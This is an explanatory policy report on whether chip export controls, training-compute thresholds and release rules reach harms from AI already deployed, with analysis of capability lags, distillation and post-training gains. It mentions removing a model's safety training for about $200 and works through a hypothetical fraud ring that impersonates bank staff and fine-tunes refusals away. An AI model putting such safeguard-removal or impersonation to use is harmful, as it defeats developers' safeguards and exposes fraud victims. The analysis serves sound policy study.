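# Whether controls on AI chips and frontier training reach harms from AI that is already deployed

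## What the controls act on and what a deployed model still needs

Upstream controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that act on computer chips, data centres, training runs or the release of a model, before the model reaches its users. Downstream controls act afterwards, on applications, platforms, users and conduct. Governments have built up upstream controls since 2022, partly to hold back military rivals and partly out of concern about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Many models are also now open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them. A control reaches a harm if it acts on something the harm needs in order to occur, so whether a rule about chips or training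 can reach harm from systems already in use depends on what that harm still needs.

### From chip to harm

Developers train large language models on chips designed by firms such as Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC with machines from the Dutch company ASML. An operator installs thousands of these chips in a data centre, joins them with fast network equipment, and uses them or rents them out. A developer then carries out a training run, in which the chips process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Cheaper work follows, such as fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples. The result is a set of files containing the weights.

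The developer of a trained model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people reach the model over the internet, which makes it a hosted model, or it can publish the weights. In both cases, other firms build applications around the model, and people use those applications for their own purposes. Any harm comes last, for example when somebody loses money or a hospital loses its records.

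Training a model takes a very different amount of computing power from using it. Developers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a training run achieves about 30 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes some 94 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips working for 39 days. At the paper's rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $520 million. A run of 10^25 operations would need a tenth of the chip-hours and money. Newer chips are faster, but such runs still need a large data centre.

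Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2024 a single copy of a frontier model needed perhaps a few dozen chips, and a well-known image generator already ran, slowly, on a phone. Across all users, however, inference takes more computing power than training. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A company serving millions of people therefore needs a great many chips for as long as the service runs, while a person with one copy of a modest model needs very few.

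### The controls now in use

Chip export rules act at the start of this path. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later, leaving out consumer products such as gaming chips. By autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to ship them anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China and certain other states. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rules to remote computing through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A licensing officer can review and block a declared sale but learns nothing from it about who downloads a model or what they do with it.

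Training-compute thresholds sort models by the size of the training run. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the Act's systemic-risk class. The European Commission estimated the cost of such a run at tens of millions, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty extends to the planning stage, because developers have to set aside computing power long before the run begins. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

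California set its threshold ten times higher than Europe's. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers of the largest models must produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency, which gathers evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. Both the European and Californian rules give officials information about large training runs and hold developers accountable for them, but neither requires developers to get permission to train.

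Lawmakers in both places knew that a count of operations is a rough guide to danger. The AI Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, treats 10^25 operations as an initial figure for regulators to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature went further, saying that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, under the European rules, someone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot know the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines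 substitute a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Release conditions apply when a developer wants to let others use a model. The European duties are partly of this kind, since a provider that puts a systemic-risk model on the market must assess and reduce its risks. The United States has tried to set such conditions through export law. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of certain closed models' weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it exempted every model whose weights were public. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule and also removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records.

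In June 2026 the department acted on a hosted service instead. It told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the company needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The shutdown was possible only because the weights were still on servers that Anthropic controlled.

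### The case for acting on computing power

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, set out the standard argument for controlling AI through computing power, or compute. They start with how much frontier developers depend on it. The compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months over thirteen years, far faster than chips got cheaper, because developers kept spending more and getting better models in return. Data and algorithms matter too, but datasets and published methods are easy to copy.

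Compute differs from both in four respects. It is detectable, because a training cluster can fill a building the size of several football fields and draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. It is excludable, because two people cannot use the same processing capacity at once and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can quantify it by counting chips and rating their speed. Finally, few firms make it. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when the paper appeared.

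All this shows that control is feasible. The paper also argues that control is needed, because rules on deployment, which are enough for most products, may not be enough for AI. First, a regulator cannot find every copy of a model, because a copy needs little compute to run and is easy to pass on, whether the developer published the weights or a thief took them. Second, some uses could cause damage far out of proportion to their scale. Somebody who designs a pathogen with a model's help needs to succeed only once, on one machine, and can then share the design. For risks of that size, the paper calls for a check before the weights exist, while the developer still has to assemble a very large cluster.

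The argument rests on good measurements of the growth of training runs and the concentration of chipmaking. Its forecasts are less certain, such as the prediction that a country cut off from chips would find it very hard to build a separate supply chain. The authors call many of their proposals exploratory.

Sastry and colleagues also concede that these controls have limits. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the compute needed for any given level of ability each year, so controls that still cover the newest capabilities stop covering older ones. Specialised models can be dangerous at small scale. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10^23 operations, at most a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A separate group of researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with $200 and one graphics processor. Buyers evade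 chip controls through smuggling and cloud rental. Wider monitoring threatens privacy, and central control over compute concentrates power. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls cannot reliably reach the hardware used for models that need little compute, and that those models will require other policies.

Their comparison with nuclear weapons fails at the same point. They liken training to uranium enrichment, a slow and costly step that inspectors can watch. A bomb design has often not been enough to build a weapon, because the holder still needs the material. But a person with moderate skill can use published model weights without repeating the costly training. They suggest that, for many capabilities, compute controls may determine only when those capabilities become available and to whom.

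### The objection from weights that are already public

Critics start from these concessions. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the usual picture of large, visible, closed models the "Big Compute" paradigm. He expects it to weaken because of small models, hidden models, models that users improve after release, training spread over many sites, and open weights, all of which reinforce one another. He adds that in Europe, a developer below the threshold can mostly decide for itself whether a model is safe to release. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a related strategic argument that policymakers overrate chip denial and underrate the places where AI systems interact with the world, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools.

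In its simplest form, the objection is that a person who has downloaded a model needs no licence or account to keep using it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers cannot recall released weights, and users can bypass the built-in safeguards. A stricter limit on next year's training runs does not change copies people have already downloaded.

Defenders and critics of the controls largely agree that copies of a model cost little to run and are hard to find. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to act before release, while their critics say it means that acting then comes too late. The defence holds for models that nobody has yet trained or published, and the objection holds for models people have already downloaded. A rule could also apply at the moment of release, between these two stages. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*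 argues for one. It says that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can still change the course of a young technology but does not know what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is plain, the technology has become expensive and slow to change. Bengio and colleagues see a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI, where acting early can entrench rules that do not work and waiting can leave people exposed.

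### Four things a harm may still need

The dispute becomes easier to settle for one harm at a time. An upstream control can reach a harm only if the harm still needs at least one of these:

- (a) **A capability not yet public.** If no available model can do what the harm requires, limits on training or release can postpone it. How long they can do so depends on the capability lag, the time a frontier capability takes to appear in open-weight models or on ordinary hardware.
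- (b) **More computing power than anyone can obtain unnoticed.** Controls on chips and data centres work on this need, and it depends on the scale of the operation as well as on the model.
- (c) **A provider able to refuse.** Somebody must stand between the user and the model, with the power to turn down a request or close an account.
- (d) **Further new models.** Some harms last only while the tools keep improving, because the people on the other side learn to recognise the old ones.

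Controls can reach a harm that passes the test, but they may still fail to. A smuggler may get the chips anyway, or a provider may not look for the harm. If a harm needs none of the four, no upstream control can reach it, however strict. Reducing it then depends on downstream controls and on adaptation, the changes in society that make a capability less harmful once it has spread.

Suppose six people run a fraud by text message. They pose as a bank's security staff and have a model carry on the conversations in a dozen languages, at first through an ordinary paid account with a hosted service. Public models already write fluent, polite messages, a few hundred conversations a day take little computing power, and the ring has no use for a better model, so (a), (b) and (d) all fail. But (c) holds, because the provider can notice the pattern and close the account, though the ring may open another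 under a false name and lose only a few days. Tighter chip licences or a lower training threshold would not help the provider close accounts faster, since it already has its chips and the model has finished training.

Then the ring downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a desktop computer with a gaming card. Now (c) fails as well. If the model declines to impersonate a bank, the ring can fine-tune the refusal away. The $200 that was enough to do this to Llama 2 buys about 36 hours on one H100 at the price used earlier, or about 4 × 10^19 operations at the speed used earlier. The European threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 is more than 80,000 times higher. None of the upstream controls in use acts on anything this ring still needs. The bank can delay suspicious payments, the phone company can check who is sending the messages, and the police can make arrests.

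The ring would have some of these needs again if its aims or the bank's defences changed. To hold a million telephone conversations at once, it would have to rent so many servers that a cloud company would probably notice, and (b) would hold. To break into the bank's own systems, it might need a capability that no public model has. If the bank learned to recognise messages written by the downloaded model, the ring would have to wait for a newer one.

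## How limits on training delay the spread of new capabilities

A limit on training can delay a capability but not prevent it permanently, because the cost of training a model to any fixed standard keeps falling. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to two trends. Machine-learning processors gave about twice as many operations per dollar every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for image classification every nine months. Together these trends would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold annual fall implied by the ImageNet prices. The cost of training language models has fallen similarly. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost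 at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

### Cheaper training widens access and raises the frontier

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how falling costs affect developers with different budgets. Hardware prices determine how many operations a sum of money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. By performance they mean something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. As hardware prices fall and algorithms improve, a given level of performance takes less money each year, which they call the access effect. A given sum also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

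Their illustration has three actors with fixed budgets: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor is the first able to afford it, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor's newest models are well past X.

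Because new capabilities reach large developers first, Pilz and colleagues think these companies can give the rest of society warning. The dangerous capabilities they consider, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, helping to design biological weapons or evading human control, probably require high performance. If so, they will mostly appear first in the models of a few companies with very large clusters. A government that requires those companies to test their models and share the results can learn what many other people will be able to do later.

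The value of the warning depends on how well developers test their models. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly, and a developer that does not test for it may learn of it from users after release. Like Sastry and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues make an exception for small specialised models.

This analysis rests on three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everybody benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and each actor can use only the models it trains itself. Relaxing the first two tends to lengthen the largest developers' lead. Investment in training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among those developers, and they have stopped publishing many of their methods. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Relaxing the third assumption can eliminate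 the lead, because others can use a model once its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

### Working out the delay

Pilz and colleagues did not attach numbers to their curves. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, however, the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer first reaches some level of performance with a training run of C operations, and that the operations needed fall f-fold each year. After t years the same level takes C/f^t operations. A second developer, who can afford only 1/g of the original run, catches up when C/f^t equals C/g, so

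t = ln(g) / ln(f).

If a government cuts the second developer's compute by a further factor of k, the time becomes ln(gk)/ln(f), which is ln(k)/ln(f) years longer.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (f) | Time to catch up with 1/100 of the original compute | Delay added by halving compute | Delay added by a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5 months | 1.3 years |
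| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2 months | 7 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a hundredfold cut in compute adds only twice the delay of a tenfold one. A given cut also adds the same delay whether a developer is close behind the leader or far behind. The cut must last, however, because doubling compute every year has the same effect as doubling f. At f = 3, that shortens the second developer's catch-up time from 4.2 years to 2.6. A chip control that stops a developer's cluster from growing can therefore matter as much as one that makes it smaller.

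The value of f depends on whether one counts operations, which only better algorithms reduce, or the cost in dollars, which cheaper hardware also reduces. A developer that cannot buy newer chips loses the gain from cheaper hardware.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. The usual reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The study covered pre-training, the main run on a large body of general text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that did the most with the least training compute, and includes the gains from training after the main run.

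The higher range may overstate how fast training itself improves, because developers of later models have had more time to tune them to well-known tests and can learn from a stronger model's output. Progress made by learning from another model still counts fully, though, in predicting when a capability will spread. The disagreement matters for policy because a tenfold cut in compute delays a capability by two years at the bottom of the range and by seven months at the top.

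For the public as a whole, the delay lasts until the first capable developer publishes its model's weights. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year (f = 3), a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up after 2.1 years. If it then publishes the weights, a group with a hundredth of the leader's compute, which would have needed 4.2 years, gets the capability the same day, as does someone with no training budget.

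### How far behind open-weight models have been

Analysts measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when closed models first performed as well as a new open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025 it had reported an average of three months and about 7 points. Scores for individual models are rough. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an estimated score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.

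General scores may not predict dangerous skills, so hacking ability should be measured separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports how models did on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from puzzles for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

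The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the researchers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI combined the two results into a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

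*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar conclusion about the same model. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. The overall lag was about six months, somewhat longer than Epoch AI's average.

The choice of test seems to explain part of such differences. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, in which models translate programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 was well below the older Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on *SWE-bench Verified*, a public coding test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent. On the private test, they scored 42 and 61 per cent.

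Other analysts have found the same pattern across many tests. *How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month lag on public benchmarks would be seven or eight months. Private tests could exaggerate the difference, because testers sometimes run open models through third-party services that may degrade them, though the analysts thought the main testers had been careful about this.

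All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier was where the laggard is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to reach today's frontier. Policy depends mostly on the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure in advance. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was level with a model from February, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps.

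Later tests suggest that open-weight models have not caught up quickly with closed ones in cyber capabilities. A joint British and American evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*. In October, the newer GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index, according to its *Open-weight models*. That index differs from the British tests, which had put the gap at four months, so the increase may reflect the change of method as much as a change in the models.

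Even the longer of these lags is shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 142.0 on its index and estimated its training compute at 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, scored 142.2 with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth as much. For an eightfold gap in compute, the formula gives a delay of 1.9 years with f = 3 and six months even with f = 60. Estimates of closed models' compute are uncertain, and Anthropic may have used more compute than that score required. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that followers have help the formula doesn't account for.

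### Training on another model's answers

One likely source of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's output. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and uses the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, as training examples. It does not need the stronger model's weights. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models.

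In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asked whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. The amount of data needed is not an obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The compute savings vary greatly between tests. Other developers' smaller models, once trained on R1's answers, matched the mathematics scores of models that had used roughly hundreds of times more pre-training compute, but the saving was only several-fold on graduate-level science questions. Ho cautiously guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities and does not close a tenfold gap.

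A model's size limits how much it can learn from a larger one. DeepSeek-R1 solved 80 per cent of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Among models trained on its answers, one with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights) solved 73 per cent, one with 7 billion solved 56 per cent and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 per cent. Models distilled in this way may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work, and learning to reason well across many settings still seems to need large-scale training by trial and error.

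If distillation cuts the compute needed to a fifth, then by the formula it cancels 70 per cent (ln(5)/ln(10)) of the delay that a tenfold cut in chips would have added, whatever the value of f. But a follower cannot distil a model before it can query it, and Epoch AI notes that a new training run may take about three months even when the developer knows exactly what to do. An average lag of four months is close to that minimum, though followers also make their own progress while they wait.

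Companies whose models are copied through distillation also have some control over the delay, because they can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk or offer their strongest models only to selected customers. The Decoder's report on Kimi K3 raised distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness at hacking. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few for a copy to learn from. That would explain the weakness, but the evidence is thin.

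### Whether the lead lasts

The warning that Pilz and colleagues describe depends on large investors continuing to advance. They give several reasons why this may stop. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now improves accuracy very little. Returns to compute may also diminish without a clear ceiling. In both cases smaller developers keep catching up while the leaders gain little, and the leaders' main remaining advantage is that they can run more copies at once.

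*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extends this argument. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarizes it. The paper compares a leading model, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, which double effective compute about every eight months. The leader pulls away at first, but the difference between their prediction errors later shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing.

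The result follows from the scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to error. Error falls towards a floor, so a rich developer's lead over a poor one cannot exceed the poor developer's distance from that floor, and that distance shrinks as hardware and algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that every hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the error above the floor. If a poor developer's error is 1.0 above the floor, a rich developer with a hundred times the compute is at 0.5. At the rate above, better hardware and algorithms give both a hundredfold gain in about 4.4 years, which brings them to 0.5 and 0.25. The rich developer still has a hundred times the compute, but its lead in error has halved from 0.5 to 0.25.

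If the argument holds, controls on large training runs become less effective over time, because smaller runs eventually produce nearly the same model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that rules aimed at large companies can work while those companies are still well ahead. Later, governments may also need to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

A small difference in prediction error can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. The researchers say that small advantages may decide contests between opponents, and that their result may not hold for models that learn from data generated by other models or that go beyond imitating people. Much recent progress in reasoning came from trial-and-error training, which goes beyond imitation. Benchmark scores also do not show convergence yet. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between open and closed models was 7 points in October 2025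 and 8 in May 2026, although the index does not measure prediction error and seven months is a short test.

### Whether chip controls slowed Chinese developers

The largest real-world test of a limit on compute is the American restriction on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022. Its defenders can point to Epoch AI's figures, which show that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a Chatham House commentary, is critical of the controls but says they appear to have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

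According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier of the capabilities index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has suggested that the gap may actually be widening.

Limits on compute may set Chinese developers back more than a count of their chips would show. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes University of Chicago research that sorted algorithmic improvements by whether they help at every scale or only in very large training runs. The researchers tested several on a language model with only 165 million parameters, and those that worked at that scale together cut the compute needed about 3.5-fold. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it 10- to 50-fold or more, but only when a lot of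 compute is used. Developers without large clusters would struggle to discover and check improvements of that kind. The researchers inferred much of the pattern at large scale from published work, not from their own experiments.

Critics of the controls point to DeepSeek. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Chatham House argues that such results come from better algorithms and synthetic data, and that Chinese laboratories are working around hardware limits. It adds that smugglers have reportedly moved chips through Malaysia and Singapore, and that Washington weakened its policy by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a 25 per cent tariff. Chinese developers could also rent chips in other countries, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing came too late to affect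 these results.

DeepSeek's success shows that the controls did not prevent a strong Chinese model, but it cannot show how much better the model would have been, or how much sooner it would have come, with more chips. Josephson concludes from the same case that export controls slow progress without stopping it, because the methods that saved DeepSeek the most compute work best at large scale. The controls cannot have caused the whole compute gap that their defenders cite, since American companies also had more money and could pay higher salaries. Ho tentatively guesses that the gap has changed little over time, and that this is why the lag in capabilities has stayed fairly steady.

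If the controls left Chinese developers with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had, the formula gives an added delay of a year at f = 3, five months at f = 16 and three months at f = 60. Unless Chinese companies would otherwise have overtaken the Americans, the controls cannot have added more than the observed gap, which averaged seven months. Distillation may have hidden some of the effect, and private tests might show a longer gap. On this evidence, the controls probably added months of delay, and claims that they added several years or none are hard to support.

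Those months of delay also affect people outside China. The open-weight models that drew official testing in the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, all come from Chinese companies, so whatever slows these companies also slows the supply of downloadable models. Chip rules don't directly control whether companies publish their models, and companies have changed their minds about this in both directions. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba, which has long published many open-weight models, has recently leaned towards keeping new ones closed.

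## How a model becomes more capable after its training ends

If every developer stopped training new frontier models, people would keep improving the existing ones. They could fine-tune them, connect them to search engines and databases, write better software around them, let them reason for longer before answering, or build them into products. These post-training enhancements improve a finished model without another large training run. The previous section calculated delays as if a model's ability were fixed when its training ended, so the size of these later gains affects how much delay a limit on training would actually produce.

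### Converting the gains into training compute

Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have been needed to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores p, and the same model with an enhancement scores p*. If an unenhanced model would need C' operations to reach p*, the gain is C'/C.

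Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, shows how this works. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system, which took about 0.1 per cent of its original training compute. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other enhancements:

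| Enhancement | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 0.1% | unchanged | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates |
| WebGPT, fine-tuned to use a web browser | 0.01% | unchanged | over 13 on question answering |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | none | 10 times | over 9 on many tests |
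| LATS, an agent program that plans and retries | none | about 80 times | over 10 on a coding test |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | 0.05% | 200 times | over 26 on a mathematics test |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 0.31% | unchanged | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 18 months of progress on that task.

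An enhancement may help with only some tasks, as a calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training helps with nearly everything. The InstructGPT row shows how uneven a gain can be. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from other researchers' papers. The Toolformer figure also compares two different families of model. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates informative in aggregate, though they could not tell how large the combined effect of several enhancements would be.

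### What later tests measured

Fine-tuning has become a much larger undertaking since 2023. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the latest methods of the Chinese company DeepSeek. After the main training run, the company gives the model large numbers of artificial tasks, such as repairing a program, and rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check. At its peak, this process needed millions of simulated computers at once. DeepSeek used no new algorithms at this stage and credits essentially all of the gains from it to more varied and better-checked tasks.

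Before post-training, V4.1-Flash was roughly level with V4-Pro, a larger DeepSeek model, on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Afterwards, it solved 30 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, a hard set of command-line tasks, while V4-Pro solved 12 per cent. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, V4.1-Flash scored 15 per cent and V4-Pro scored 5 per cent. These are the developer's own results, and V4-Pro started out better at recalling facts, but the gap between the models was much wider after post-training.

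Tools can also close a gap between models. DeepSeek reports that, without tools, its V4.1-Flash correctly answered 37 per cent of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 56 per cent. With tools, both scored about 64 per cent. A model that can look things up or run a calculation does not need to have learned as much in training.

Once a model has been trained to use extra reasoning time, longer reasoning needs no more training compute, but it takes more compute at each use. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has an adjustable effort setting. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67 to 76 per cent, with about 2.5 times as much output. On very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 25 to 66 per cent as the average answer grew from 29,000 to 86,000 tokens. On a science test where the model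 already scored about 90 per cent, it gained 1.3 points. The last step up in effort lengthened the model's work on long tasks by 60 to 80 per cent, with very little improvement.

Developers can also have several copies of a model work together at run time. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild whole programs, a team of V4.1-Flash agents produced a nearly complete program in 30 per cent of attempts after eight hours, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. DeepSeek, which had trained the model to delegate, calls these results preliminary.

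The gain from integration into products is the hardest to measure, because integration mainly changes what a model can act on. Integration mainly requires programmers' time and access to accounts and records. Davidson and colleagues mention a project that connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, which gave the model new abilities without changing its weights. Products also supply material for further training. DeepSeek's staff and partners use its models in their daily work and report failures, and the company builds imitations of the business software involved to recreate those failures in the next round of training.

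Some evidence suggests that developers tune models and products to fit each other. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5 per cent higher on ten scenarios with Anthropic's own agent kit than with a general-purpose one.

### One model with different agent software

Agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, lets a model carry out a long job. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results and selects which parts of the growing record the model sees. Since programmers can rewrite this software without changing the model's weights, researchers can measure its effect by varying the software while keeping the model fixed.

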